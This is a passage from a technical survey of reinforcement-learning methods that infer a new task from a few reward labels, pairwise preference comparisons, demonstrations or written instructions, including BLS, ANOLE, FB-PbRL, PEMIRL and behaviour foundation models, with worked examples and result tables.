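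Rupf and colleagues tested OpTI-BFM with a 50-dimensional forward-backward model on four tasks each for the walker, the cheetah and a quadruped. In these experiments, the successor features were inexact, the rewards were not exactly weighted sums of the features, and the agent approximated the maximum by comparing 128 random candidates. Within five episodes, OpTI-BFM performed as well as the same model with a z computed from 50,000 labelled states. A posterior-sampling variant, which draws z from a Gaussian centred on ẑ, avoids the search for a maximum but did noticeably worse on the cheetah. LoLA, which searches for a good z by trial and error without using the linear structure, improved more slowly than OpTI-BFM. OpTI-BFM could also follow a target speed that changed during an episode, as long as older labels were given less weight.

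Five episodes here contain 5,000 steps, each with a reward label. To reduce that number, Rupf and colleagues let the agent ask for a label only when the label's expected information, ln(1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ), exceeds a threshold. In the example with two labels on the diagonal, the expected information would be 0.17 for another label at (1, 1), 0.44 for one at (1, 0) and 1.10 for one at (1, −1). On the easier tasks, this rule cut the number of labels by more than a factor of ten without hurting performance. But with a high threshold, the agent has to act for longer to collect enough labels.

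Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) develop a very similar method in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*. They point out that a labelled dataset may be impossible to prepare in advance if the reward is direct feedback from a user, who can only respond to what the agent does. In a 9-by-9 grid with nine features and noisy rewards, their agent could carry out the best policy after about 100 to 150 rewards. Labelling each of the 81 cells once would have required fewer rewards, though noise would have made that dataset less reliable. The agent explored only as far as its features required. When each feature indicated whether the agent was in a certain block of cells, the agent had no reason to visit the far corners of a block. This saves time if the features capture the task, but if the reward depends on a particular corner, the agent may never discover that.

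### When a good fit gives a poor policy

Least squares finds the weights that best reproduce the labels on average, but the agent needs weights that lead to good behaviour. If the features can express the reward exactly, the same weights do both. Otherwise, a close fit can still produce a poor policy, as Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*. Least squares counts every labelled state equally, and the states with the highest reward are often rare.

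For example, an agent might be in a corridor with four positions, where the features are the position and a constant. A person labels ten states at each of positions 0, 1 and 2, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 respectively, and a single state at position 3 with a reward of 5. The best-fitting straight line through these labels slopes downwards. It predicts 2.7 at position 0 and 0.9 at position 3, so the agent walks to position 0 and stays there, although the highest reward is at the other end.

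Tu and colleagues prove that the return lost through an incorrect reward function is at most

‖ΔM‖₁ · ‖Δr‖_∞

Here ‖Δr‖_∞ is the largest error in the reconstructed reward at any state, and ‖ΔM‖₁ measures how much the agent's policy differs from the optimal one in the states it visits. The agent loses nothing if either factor is zero, so an inaccurate reward function does no harm if it still leads the agent to visit the same states as the optimal policy. Least squares addresses only the reward error, and it minimizes the average squared error, while the bound depends on the largest error.

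Nobody knows in advance which states the optimal policy will visit. Tu and colleagues use the ordering of the rewards as a substitute, since optimal policies tend to spend their time in high-reward states. Their method, BLS, divides the labelled states into a high-reward group G and a remainder N, then starts from the least-squares solution and adjusts z to reduce

log Σ_G exp(−z · φ(s)) + log Σ_N exp(z · φ(s)) + λ · E[(z · φ(s) − ẑ · φ(s))²]

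The first sum is large if any state in G has a low predicted reward, and the second is large if any state in N has a high one. In the corridor, with only position 3 in G, the two sums total 4.7 for the least-squares slope of −0.59 and 2.3 for a slope of +0.59. The positive slope would send the agent in the correct direction. The λ term keeps the predictions near those of least squares, so a large λ could keep the slope negative.

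BLS takes about a second to compute and leaves the policies unchanged. Tu and colleagues tested it on nine navigation and manipulation problems with sparse rewards, using five methods of learning features. Success rose from 28.7% to 35.1% on average. The largest gain, from 32.6% to 45.3%, was with TD-JEPA, a recent method that learns features by predicting future states. The gains were generally smaller with camera images as input, and one of the five methods hardly changed (23.2% to 23.3%). BLS also raised the return on 18 of 20 standard control tasks with dense rewards and on 42 of 45 tasks with a simulated humanoid.

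Adding features without adding labels can worsen the problem that BLS addresses. In one maze, Tu and colleagues increased the number of features from 50 to 500 and kept the same number of labels. Success fell from 74.3% to 9.2% with least squares, but only from 87.7% to 79.6% with BLS. A longer feature list can express more reward functions, but least squares must then estimate more weights from the same number of labels, so it can get more of them wrong.

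On one problem, in which a robot arm moves a cube, the method lowered success for three of the five kinds of features. The right value of λ also depends on the task. Sparse rewards favour a small λ and dense rewards a large one, and in the sparse-reward tests Tu and colleagues used values from 0.3 to 20, depending on the features and the type of input. They describe the link between the ordering of rewards and good behaviour as an empirical observation without proof.

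### What a person would have to provide

In all these experiments, a program computed the labels. The table roughly estimates the time a person would need to supply them at two seconds each, with PEARL for comparison.

| Method | Labels per task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| FRE | 32 | 1 minute |
| PEARL | 400 | 13 minutes |
| OpTI-BFM, labelling every step | 5,000 | 2.8 hours |
| BLS | 10,000 to 50,000 | 5.6 to 28 hours |

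The methods might work with fewer labels than the experiments used, but FRE is the only one of the four whose reported results come from an amount of labelling that most people would find easy. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's ratings depended on how well the learner had been behaving. FRE probably avoids part of this problem because its labels are for separate states from old recordings. The problem could return with OpTI-BFM, because the person rates the agent while it is learning.

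Labelling a single state can still be hard in other ways. Frans and colleagues had to add the robot's speed to the encoder's input because the reward depended on it and the recorded state did not supply it in a suitable form. A person looking at a still image of a running robot would also have difficulty judging its speed. No label on a single state can express a preference about how smoothly the robot moves over several seconds.

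The linear methods solve one problem with numerical ratings. In the earlier cheetah example, the agent inferred the wrong target speed when a user doubled every rating. With least squares, doubling every label doubles ẑ, which selects the same policy, because the best behaviour for a reward function is also the best for twice that function. The scale of the labels can still affect how much OpTI-BFM explores, because its exploration bonus does not double with them. FRE does not guarantee the same policy when the labels are doubled, because its encoder sorts rewards by size into 32 learned categories.

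Shifting all the labels by a constant is more harmful than stretching their scale, because it can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose the only feature is the robot's position, and a person who prefers lower positions gives −1 to position 1 and −2 to position 2. Least squares without a size penalty gives z = −1, so the robot correctly moves towards lower positions. Another person with the same preference uses only positive numbers and labels the two positions 2 and 1. Now z = 0.8, and the robot moves towards higher positions. Adding a constant feature would fix this, but a learned set of features may not be able to represent a constant.

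The agent can pursue only objectives that its pre-training prepared it for, whatever the labels. Bagot and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot work if the reward depends on something the features leave out. FRE is similarly limited by its choice of random functions. A person giving labels could not easily detect either problem, because the agent would still compute a z and appear to act on it competently.

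BLS suggests a way to ask people for less precise labels. Its ranking terms depend only on which states count as better and which as worse, so they would be the same for the person who gave −1 and −2 as for the person who gave 2 and 1. Only its starting point and the λ term depend on the numbers themselves.

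## Can an agent infer the task from people's comparisons?

In a preference query, the agent shows a person two actions or two trajectories and asks which better serves the objective. The answer does not depend on the scale of the person's ratings. Adding 3 to every rating does not change the answer either, as long as the trajectories are equally long, because both totals rise by the same amount.

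But each answer carries little information. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so ten answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tasks. In the target-speed example, two exact rewards were enough to identify one speed in a continuous range. An agent that relies on comparisons therefore has to choose its questions well or already know a lot from earlier tasks.

Most methods link comparisons to rewards through the Bradley–Terry model. If a person's total rewards for two trajectories are R₁ and R₂, the person prefers the first with probability

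exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

In this model, a person comparing two trajectories with equal total reward picks each one 50% of the time. They pick the better trajectory 73% of the time when the totals differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3, so they make mistakes mostly when the two trajectories are about equally good.

### ANOLE: questions that split a pool of tasks

ANOLE, the system by Ren and colleagues, has a policy and critic like PEARL's but no context encoder. Instead, during meta-training it learns a separate Gaussian over z for each training task. It also learns a predictor f(τ₁ ≻ τ₂; z), which estimates the probability that a person whose task is z would prefer trajectory τ₁ to τ₂. The predictor is a Bradley–Terry model whose rewards come from a network that takes z as input.

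In a new task, ANOLE works as follows:

1. Draw a pool of candidate embeddings from the training tasks' Gaussians.
2. Sample 100 pairs of trajectories from stored experience and choose the pair that best divides the pool.
3. Ask the person which of the two is better, and add one mismatch to every candidate for which the predictor favoured the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the questions run out, then give the policy the candidate with the fewest mismatches.

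Because the trajectories come from old recordings, the agent can identify the objective before it has acted in the new task at all.

In the earlier four-place example, one of A, B, C and D is the goal. The agent can ask a person to compare a trajectory through A and B with one through C and D, and the answer eliminates two candidates. Asking them to compare A and C with B and D then leaves one. Asking about A alone and B alone would be worse, because a person whose goal is C or D would have no reason to choose either.

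### Allowing for wrong answers

If the first answer is wrong, this halving procedure discards the true goal for good. ANOLE avoids this by using Berlekamp's volume, a measure that Elwyn Berlekamp introduced in 1968 for communication over unreliable channels. Mathematicians have since applied it to the Rényi–Ulam game, in which one player thinks of something and the other guesses it from yes-or-no answers, some of which may be wrong.

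The volume counts the sequences of answers that are still possible. Suppose the agent will ask K questions in total and at most E of the answers will be wrong. After k answers, a candidate with m mismatches has the volume

C(K − k, 0) + C(K − k, 1) + … + C(K − k, E − m)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. Each term counts the ways in which j more errors could fall among the remaining questions. A candidate with more than E mismatches has a volume of zero. (The definition that Ren and colleagues print counts mismatches only up to the previous answer, but their proof requires the latest one as well.)

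With five questions and at most one error, each of the four candidates can produce six sequences of answers, one with no error and five with an error in one of the five places, for a total of 4 × (1 + 5) = 24. Five yes-or-no answers can form 2⁵ = 32 sequences, so the 24 can all be different. Four questions are not enough, because they would require 4 × (1 + 4) = 20 different sequences and only 2⁴ = 16 exist. Without errors, two questions are enough.

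The table shows how the volumes change if the person prefers A and B to C and D, then A and C to B and D, and finally A alone to B and C.

| Candidate | Start | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 12 | 6 | 3 |

Ren and colleagues prove that the volumes left by the two possible answers to a question add up to the current volume, so an even split is best. ANOLE therefore chooses the question whose worse answer leaves the least volume. After the first answer, repeating the question would leave a volume of 8 or 4, while the new question would leave 6 either way, so ANOLE asks the new one.

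After three consistent answers, only A is left. If the third answer had been the opposite, A, B and C would have one mismatch each. The one permitted error would already have happened, so the two remaining questions would be enough to choose among the three.

Tolerating errors reduces the number of tasks that ANOLE can consider. The experiments used ten questions and allowed for two errors, so each candidate started with a volume of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. ANOLE sets the size of its pool by dividing 1,024 by this number, so the pool had only 18 candidates. This is probably enough for an ant that has to run in an unknown direction. If the candidates pointed in random directions, the nearest would be about 9.5 degrees off on average. But 18 candidates would cover a task with many unknowns very thinly.

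### Results with simulated answers

Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six locomotion problems in which the agent did not know which way to run, how fast or where to. A program compared the true returns of the two trajectories and reversed its answer 20% of the time. Over eight training runs, ANOLE did better with its ten questions than

- greedy binary search, which ignores a candidate after one mismatch,
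- random questions put to the same kind of pool,
- PEARL with an encoder that reads pairs of trajectories sorted by preference,
- the same encoder trained with 20% of its comparisons reversed.

A candidate pool with random questions also beat both versions of PEARL, which used random questions too. PEARL's encoders were apparently poor at turning comparisons into a task estimate. An encoder has to learn what each comparison implies, whereas ANOLE can run its predictor for every candidate. However, both PEARL versions kept settings chosen for numerical rewards, so better tuning might have helped them.

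The usefulness of Berlekamp's volume depends on the kind of errors people make. Greedy search performed as well as ANOLE when every answer was correct. When the simulated answers followed the Bradley–Terry model, greedy search and random questions both did about as well as ANOLE, because most comparisons were clear and errors were rare. The volume helped when errors were equally likely on every question, as they might be if a person sometimes pressed the wrong button. Even then it could not remove all the harm, because ANOLE allows for only two wrong answers in ten, and a 20% error rate produces more than two about a third of the time.

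ANOLE's meta-training normally uses true rewards. In an additional experiment, Ren and colleagues instead trained the policy on rewards inferred from comparisons, and ANOLE still clearly outperformed the versions of PEARL trained on true rewards. But a program computed those comparisons from the true rewards.

### Searching all the embeddings

An agent need not limit itself to a small pool. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, search the whole embedding space of a forward-backward model, the kind of behaviour foundation model that usually gets its z from labelled states. Their method, FB-PbRL, assumes that the reward is z · B(s), where B(s) is the model's list of features for a state. Let B₊ be the average of these features over the preferred segment of a trajectory and B₋ the average over the other. FB-PbRL looks for the z that minimizes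 the average of

−log [exp(z · B₊) / (exp(z · B₊) + exp(z · B₋))]

This is logistic regression on the differences B₊ − B₋. If the features are fixed, the loss is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

Suppose the two features are a robot's distances east and north, and a person prefers a segment whose features average (2, 0) to one whose features average (0, 1). The difference is (2, −1), so the preference favours the half of all possible directions of z for which 2z₁ is greater than z₂. A numerical label would have given the exact value of a weighted sum of z₁ and z₂.

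FB-PbRL can also fine-tune the model's features and policy while it searches for z. The table shows average returns on four simulated control problems with four tasks each. A program answered the 2,000 queries. The first column gives the returns of an ordinary forward-backward model that received true rewards.

| Problem | 10,000 reward labels | 2,000 comparisons, fixed model | 2,000 comparisons, fine-tuned model |
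|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 386 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 720 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 562 | 663 | 847 |
| Point mass | 399 | 69 | 571 |

With the model fixed, comparisons worked about as well as rewards on the cheetah and the quadruped, less well on the walker and very badly on the point mass, which has to reach a goal. Fine-tuning produced the best results on all four, but the model that received rewards wasn't fine-tuned, so this doesn't show that comparisons are better than rewards. Fine-tuning also adds a round of training to an otherwise quick inference. On the walker, FB-PbRL needed roughly an hour of fine-tuning to overtake the best earlier method for learning from stored comparisons.

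When Yang and colleagues cut the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200, the fine-tuned model's performance on the quadruped fell by only about 10%. They also tested FB-PbRL on existing datasets that people had labelled. It scored 70 and 89 on two versions of a problem in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, compared with 76 and 75 for DPPO, which also learns a policy without a reward model. It succeeded 71% of the time on a button-pressing problem, about the same as the best competing method (70%).

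### Learning a reward function first

The methods above choose among behaviours the agent has already learned. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) instead uses comparisons to learn a reward function and then trains a new policy on it. This takes longer but can produce behaviour that no earlier policy had.

Their method applies MAML to the reward model. Pre-training searches for weights ψ that give accurate predictions after a few gradient steps on a new task's comparisons. In the new task, the policy trains with soft actor-critic, the algorithm PEARL is built on, and the agent pauses at regular intervals to ask for a few comparisons. After each pause, the reward model restarts from ψ and adapts to all the answers so far. In simulated tests, this worked better than continuing to train the model from its latest weights.

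To choose its questions, the agent trains three reward models and looks for pairs of segments on which their predictions differ most. The number of questions varied widely:

| Problem | Who answered | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Close a window or a door | Program | 200 each |
| Unlock a door or press a button | Program | 500 each |
| Open a drawer | Program | 1,000 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | Program | 2,500 |
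| Move a point to a goal | Person | 36 |
| Reach a goal with a jointed arm | Person | 48 |
| Close a window | Person | 64 |
| Close a door | Person | 100 |

When a program answered the questions, the agents reached close to 100% success on almost all of the six robot-arm problems. They used one twentieth of the comparisons needed by PEBBLE, an earlier method that uses no data from other tasks. But policy training was still slow. With eight questions every 5,000 steps, even the 200 comparisons for the window problem were spread over 125,000 steps.

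Hejna and Sadigh also trained policies in simulation, using simulated answers, and then moved them to a real robot arm. In two reaching tasks, the arm stopped about 6 cm from the target on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE. The 6 cm average was still outside the 2.5 cm limit they had set for success.

The method can learn a new task from few comparisons only after pre-training on a huge number of them. Pre-training for the robot-arm problems used ten kinds of task with 25 variations each and 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in total. A program can generate that many from known rewards, but people could not. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) retested the method with 100 human labels for each of a few source tasks and another 100 for the new one. The method performed poorly on every problem, which they attribute to the small amount of pre-training data.

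Their own system, PrefO2O, uses no human comparisons from the new task. It represents pairs of trajectories by how they differ, matches pairs from the new task to labelled pairs from old tasks, and copies the labels across. On problems such as closing a drawer, it matched or outperformed agents trained with true rewards. This result is consistent with the argument that an agent needs some evidence about a new objective, because PrefO2O cannot find out which of two possible goals a particular person has. If one user wants the drawer closed and another wants it open, it has the same information in both cases and would copy the same labels. It can still learn that people generally like efficient and steady movement, and it can use the scene when that suggests the goal.

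An agent can also learn a task from a small number of comparisons without any training across tasks. *OPRIDE*, by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), learns a single task from stored data, and it performed well on Meta-World problems with as few as ten queries. It trains several value functions that are consistent with the answers so far, then requests a comparison of the two trajectories whose estimated relative value differs most across those functions. This focuses the queries on what affects the best policy instead of refining rewards in places the agent would never go.

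### Comparisons as context for a transformer

Dong and colleagues put comparisons into the context of an in-context agent, which then needs neither a pool of candidates nor further training. The context can be step-wise, with two proposed actions and a label for the better one at each state, or trajectory-wise, with two whole trajectories and a single label comparing them.

The paper's simplest method, DP²T, is the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) with comparisons in place of rewards. It tests whether comparisons contain enough information to infer the task, but training it still requires the optimal action for every example.

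ICPO, which uses step-wise comparisons, removes this requirement. One could first learn a score for every action from the comparisons and then train a policy to choose high-scoring actions while staying close to some reference policy. The best such policy has a simple formula, in which each action's probability is its reference probability times an exponential of its score. Solving that formula for the score makes it possible to skip the scoring model and train the policy T directly, by maximizing

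log σ(β · [log T(a₊ | s, D) − λ · log T(a₋ | s, D)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), a₊ is the preferred action, a₋ the other one, D the context and β a scaling constant. Direct preference optimization, a common way of training language models on human choices, uses the same idea.

Setting the weight λ below 1 discourages a degenerate solution in which the policy makes the preferred action more likely than the other but rarely takes either. Suppose one policy gives the preferred action a probability of 0.02 and the other action 0.001, while a second policy gives them 0.8 and 0.04. With λ = 1, the two policies score the same, because the ratio is 20 in both cases. With λ = 0.5, the bracket is −0.46 for the first policy and 1.39 for the second, so training favours the second, which usually takes the preferred action.

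For trajectory-wise comparisons, Dong and colleagues combine the reward estimator described earlier with an ordinary in-context agent, and call the combination ICRG.

The tests used a 10-by-10 Dark Room with 20 held-out goals and a robot arm with five held-out target positions. The main baseline was DPT, which had true rewards in its context and was trained with optimal actions. In the step-wise comparison tests, DPT did best overall in the Dark Room, but ICPO and DP²T matched it when the context came from a skilled policy. On the robot arm, ICPO consistently outperformed both DPT and DP²T. Trajectory-wise comparisons gave weaker results, though on the arm ICRG outperformed both DP²T and an agent trained from scratch for 1,000 episodes with true rewards.

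These results are weaker evidence that agents can infer an objective from comparisons than they seem, for several reasons. In the robot-arm experiment, the agent may not need to infer the task at all, because the description of the environment lists the target position among the agent's observations.

The trajectory-wise context has a different problem, which is that its single label carries at most one bit, while identifying one of 100 equally likely goals takes 6.6 bits. The rest must come from the trajectories themselves. In the Dark Room, the trajectories come from a policy that takes the optimal action some of the time, so their direction roughly indicates where the goal is. Nobody would have such a policy yet for a truly new task.

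Step-wise comparisons contain far more information, but they require an expert. The program that generated them chose the action with the higher advantage under the optimal policy. A person would have to know the way to the goal to say that left is better than right in an empty part of the room, and their answer gives the agent information that a reward of 0 there would not. The context also follows the preferred action at each step, so the path tends to lead to the goal.

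The agent never receives a reward, but people could hardly have produced the pre-training data. For the trajectory-wise Dark Room, Dong and colleagues generated 5,000 labelled pairs for each of 80 tasks. At ten seconds per comparison, those 400,000 labels would take a person about 1,100 hours.

The cleanest test of ICPO is a bandit problem with 20 arms in which the agent observes only which of two arms is better. The arms' values depend on ten hidden numbers that change from task to task. ICPO found good arms faster than Double Thompson Sampling, a strong algorithm for this kind of problem, even when the context came from policies unlike those in pre-training. ICPO had the advantage of having learned from 100,000 earlier contexts how the arms' values are related, which is the kind of knowledge meta-training should provide.

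### When people answer the questions

Ren and colleagues also had a person answer ANOLE's questions on three of their six problems, with 20 runs of ten questions on each. About 37 of the 600 answers (6.2%) were wrong. At that rate, more than two errors in ten answers should happen in only about 2% of runs, so ANOLE's allowance for errors was generous. The agents did better than they had when 20% of the answers were simulated errors.

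However, the test was easy in two ways. The participant compared simple two-dimensional drawings of the robot's path, shown beside an arrow marking the assigned direction. Also, two of the three problems had only two possible tasks, forward and backward, so one correct answer was enough to identify the task. Only the ant with an unknown direction required the agent to combine several answers.

People found the questions harder in Hejna and Sadigh's experiments. When the reward models disagreed most about a pair, the two options often looked identical to a person, for example because they differed only slightly in the position of a joint. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let the user skip questions, and in the robot-arm problems they chose the first half of the questions at random. With these changes, one expert user succeeded in training agents on all four problems in the human tests. With the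 same number of answers, PEBBLE failed completely at closing the window but made some progress on closing the door, which a robot can do by slamming its arm into it.

The most informative questions can be hard for people to answer. ANOLE's volume treats every answer as equally reliable, so it does not penalize pairs that differ too little for a person to judge. The Bradley–Terry model predicts more errors on close pairs, and an agent could use it to choose questions that are both informative and clear. Hejna and Sadigh recommend that future methods account for how easy a question is to answer.

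Four users, all familiar with robot learning, also trained agents on the jointed-arm problem. Each trained a better agent with the pre-trained reward model than with PEBBLE. Performance began to fall only when a user's answers agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time, though this threshold is rough because there were only four users.

The expert trained four agents at once, answering 144 questions in about 22 minutes on the easiest problem and 400 in about an hour on the hardest. That is roughly nine to eleven seconds per comparison, including time spent waiting for the agents to train. At this speed, ANOLE's ten questions would take less than two minutes, while the 2,000 in FB-PbRL's main experiments would take over five hours.

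Language models could make some of these comparisons. In a pilot study, Dong and colleagues asked several models to compare paths through the Dark Room. Small open models did badly because they could not count how often each path visited the goal. GPT-4.1, which wrote a short program to count the visits, was right on all 100 pairs. But the instructions gave the model the goal's position, which someone could have given directly to the agent.

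The human tests of ANOLE and of few-shot preference learning also assigned the objective in advance, so the researchers could mark answers as right or wrong. People who use a robot for their own purposes may be unsure what they want, or change their minds after watching it, and there is no hidden reward function to check their answers against. Preferences also differ between people, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) treats those preferences as the hidden task. Its transformer receives one type of person's past choices between pairs of language-model responses and predicts which response the same type would choose next.

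## Can demonstrations or written instructions take the place of reward?

A person who wants a robot to go to place C can guide it there or write "go to C". Either way, the robot gets evidence about the objective without rewards or comparisons.

A demonstration is informative because the demonstrator knows the task and chooses actions that depend on it, so the policy term stays in the posterior formula. Offline encoders failed because they recognized the behaviour policy and ignored the reward. But when an expert also supplies the context in a new task, the encoder should recognize the policy.

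How much the agent should infer from a demonstration depends on how reliably it expects the expert to pursue reward. Many methods make the maximum-entropy assumption that, when the dynamics are deterministic, the expert follows each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(R), where R is the trajectory's total reward. Suppose an expert in the earlier example of four equally likely goals went to C. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, an expert whose goal is C goes there with probability e/(e + 3), so the agent's belief in C should rise from 0.25 to only 0.48. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 5, it should rise to 0.98.

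### A reward function from one demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from demonstrations to a reward function that would explain them. It usually needs many demonstrations of each task. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, extended it to families of tasks, so that one demonstration of a new task can be enough. Their method, PEMIRL, trains an encoder q(z | τ) that turns a demonstration τ into a task embedding, along with a reward function f(s, a, z) and a policy π(a | s, z). It learns from a mixed pile of demonstrations, with no rewards and no record of which task each one came from. Training maximizes

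−E[KL(p_E(τ | z) ‖ p_f(τ | z))] + E[log q(z | τ)]

Here p_E is the distribution of the expert's trajectories, and p_f is the distribution that the learned reward f implies under the maximum-entropy assumption. The first term is highest when the two distributions match. For the second term, PEMIRL generates trajectories for a given z and measures how well the encoder recovers that z from them. Up to a constant, this term is a lower bound on the mutual information between z and the trajectory. Without it, training could produce a reward function that doesn't depend on z and is an average of all the tasks.

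Computing p_f exactly would require a sum over every possible trajectory, so PEMIRL uses adversarial training instead. A discriminator tries to tell the expert's actions from the policy's, using

D(s, a, z) = exp(f(s, a, z)) / (exp(f(s, a, z)) + π(a | s, z))

If the expert takes an action more often than the policy does, training the discriminator raises f for that action. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π, so the higher f leads the policy to take the action more often too. The −log π term keeps the policy from becoming too predictable.

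The table shows average returns on new tasks after one demonstration. AIRL is the same adversarial method without z. Meta-InfoGAIL infers z from the demonstration and imitates the expert, but it is not trained to recover a reward function.

| Problem | Expert | PEMIRL | Meta-InfoGAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot in a maze | −5.2 | −7.4 | −7.7 | −18.2 |
| Ant, forward or backward | 968.8 | 846.2 | 871.9 | 127.6 |
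| Sweep an object to a goal | −50.9 | −74.2 | −87.1 | −152.8 |
| Push a mug to a goal | −23.4 | −27.2 | −27.6 | −51.6 |

PEMIRL and Meta-InfoGAIL are about equally good on most of these problems, so the table alone gives little reason to learn a reward function. The learned reward function was more useful when the environment changed after the demonstration. Yu and colleagues moved the maze's barrier so that the demonstrated route no longer worked. PEMIRL's own policy then earned −28.9 and Meta-InfoGAIL's earned −29.4, but a new policy trained on the reward function that PEMIRL had inferred earned −9.0, compared with −5.4 for an expert. In another test, they disabled and shortened two of the ant's legs. A new policy trained on the inferred reward function earned 152.6, compared with −46.8 for PEMIRL's old policy and 331.2 for an expert. However, training a new policy requires a round of ordinary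 reinforcement learning in the changed environment, which gives up much of the speed of meta-learning.

### What one demonstration leaves open

Many reward functions can explain the same demonstration, but some of this ambiguity is harmless. A reward for arriving at location C and a reward for every step closer to it can lead to the same behaviour, and Yu and colleagues aim only for a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

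Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies in one maze and different ones in another. In the original maze, "reach this spot" and "pass the barrier on the right, then reach this spot" explain the expert's route equally well. They require different routes only when the barrier moves. PEMIRL's training demonstrations led to many different goals, which probably helped it connect z with the destination. If every demonstrator had also kept close to the wall, the data would not have shown whether that was part of the objective or just a habit.

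A single z can also be insufficient for a task with several stages. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a skill code for each time step. A high-level policy picks the skill, and a low-level policy picks the action. The objective contains the mutual-information term for z and a directed-information term that ties each skill code to the trajectory up to that point.

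In Chen and colleagues' kitchen problem, which uses human demonstrations, a robot has to complete four subtasks in a particular order. Their method scored 353, compared with 400 for the expert and 84 for a version without the task variable. This shows that skills help the agent carry out a long task. But they gave the policy the task variable directly in each test, so the result does not show that the agent can infer a task from a new demonstration.

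### Looking up the embedding of a demonstration

PEMIRL needs demonstrations of many related tasks before it can learn from a single new one. A behaviour foundation model doesn't, because it only has to find the right z. In a forward-backward model, z is normally the average of B(s) · r(s). Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, adapt this formula by treating the states the expert visited as the rewarded ones, which gives

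z = (1/ℓ) Σ B(sₜ₊₁)

This is the average of the features of the ℓ states in the demonstration. The calculation takes less than five seconds and doesn't need the expert's actions.

They tested it with one demonstration for each of 21 tasks, which involved a maze, a walker, a cheetah and a quadruped. On average it achieved 69% of the expert's return. The best offline imitation method, TD3-IL, achieved 70% but took about seven hours to compute a policy. Behavioural cloning, which trains a new policy to copy the expert's actions, achieved 31%.

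The average ignores the order of the states, so going to A and then B gives the same z as going to B and then A. For ordered behaviour, Pirotta and colleagues set z at every step to the features of a state slightly further along in the demonstration. This version achieved 77% and can follow a sequence of yoga poses, which no fixed z can. But it only copies one recording, so it may not be able to continue past the end, and it doesn't produce a policy the agent can reuse elsewhere.

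Averaging can also lose the exact location of a goal. Suppose the only features are the distances east and north, and the expert walks from (1, 0) to (3, 0) and stops. The average points due east, so the robot would keep walking past (3, 0). Real models have many more features, but *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) describes a similar "reward blurring" and traces it to the linear relation between rewards and z. It proposes letting fine-grained features depend on coarser information about the task.

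Retrieval also assumes that the robot still moves as it did during pre-training. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) drops this assumption without changing the pre-trained model. The paper's baseline picks the z whose policy best matches the expert's actions on average over the demonstrated states. Its proposed method picks the z with the smallest worst-case error across possible changes in how often the robot visits each state.

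For example, one z might give an error of 0.1 in nine of ten demonstrated states and 1.0 in the tenth, while another gives 0.25 in all of them. The averages are 0.19 and 0.25, so the baseline picks the first. But if changed dynamics could shift another 20% of the robot's time to that tenth state, the first z's error could rise to 0.37. The robust method therefore picks the second, whose error would stay at 0.25.

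Agrawal and colleagues used four demonstrations per task and then changed properties such as the robot's mass, joint friction or motor strength. The baseline's return generally fell fastest as the changes grew. The advantage of robust retrieval was clear when the model had pre-trained on a million transitions, but not with 100,000. Robust retrieval took five to ten minutes, compared with one minute for the baseline and more than five hours for robust methods that learn each task separately. The test also favoured retrieval, because a pre-trained behaviour foundation model had generated the demonstrations, so the available policies probably included a good match for the expert.

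PEMIRL and these retrieval methods use no true reward in training or adaptation, which is an advance on ANOLE, whose meta-training normally uses it. But most of these experiments used demonstrations from artificial experts, and both Yu and colleagues and Pirotta and colleagues trained their experts on the true reward. A person could not easily provide the demonstrations for a four-legged robot instead.

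### Acting from text alone

A written instruction doesn't require anyone to perform the task. The Text-to-Decision Agent, which served as a baseline for CoTA-DT above, acts in a new task from a description alone. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Decision Agent*, train it in three steps:

1. A transformer turns the states, actions and rewards of one trajectory into an embedding. A decoder uses this embedding to predict rewards and next states in a different trajectory from the same task, so the embedding can't just store the answers.
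2. A pre-trained language model encodes each task's written description, and training pulls that text embedding towards the embeddings of the task's trajectories.
3. A policy learns from stored data to act with the text embedding as an extra input.

The second step uses batches of N trajectories and their N descriptions. The probability that trajectory τₖ belongs with its own description lₖ is

exp(sim(τₖ, lₖ)) / Σᵢ exp(sim(τₖ, lᵢ))

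where sim is a scaled cosine similarity between the two embeddings. (The denominator printed in the paper covers only the matching pairs, but the text describes a comparison of all N × N pairings.) With four tasks, a similarity of 2 for the right description and 0 for the others gives a probability of 0.71. Training raises this probability, as well as the corresponding one for matching a description to its trajectory.

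Alignment makes the text embeddings reflect how tasks differ in practice. Before alignment, the embeddings for different target speeds were scattered with little visible order. Afterwards, they lay roughly along a line from slow to fast, and those for running directions formed a circle.

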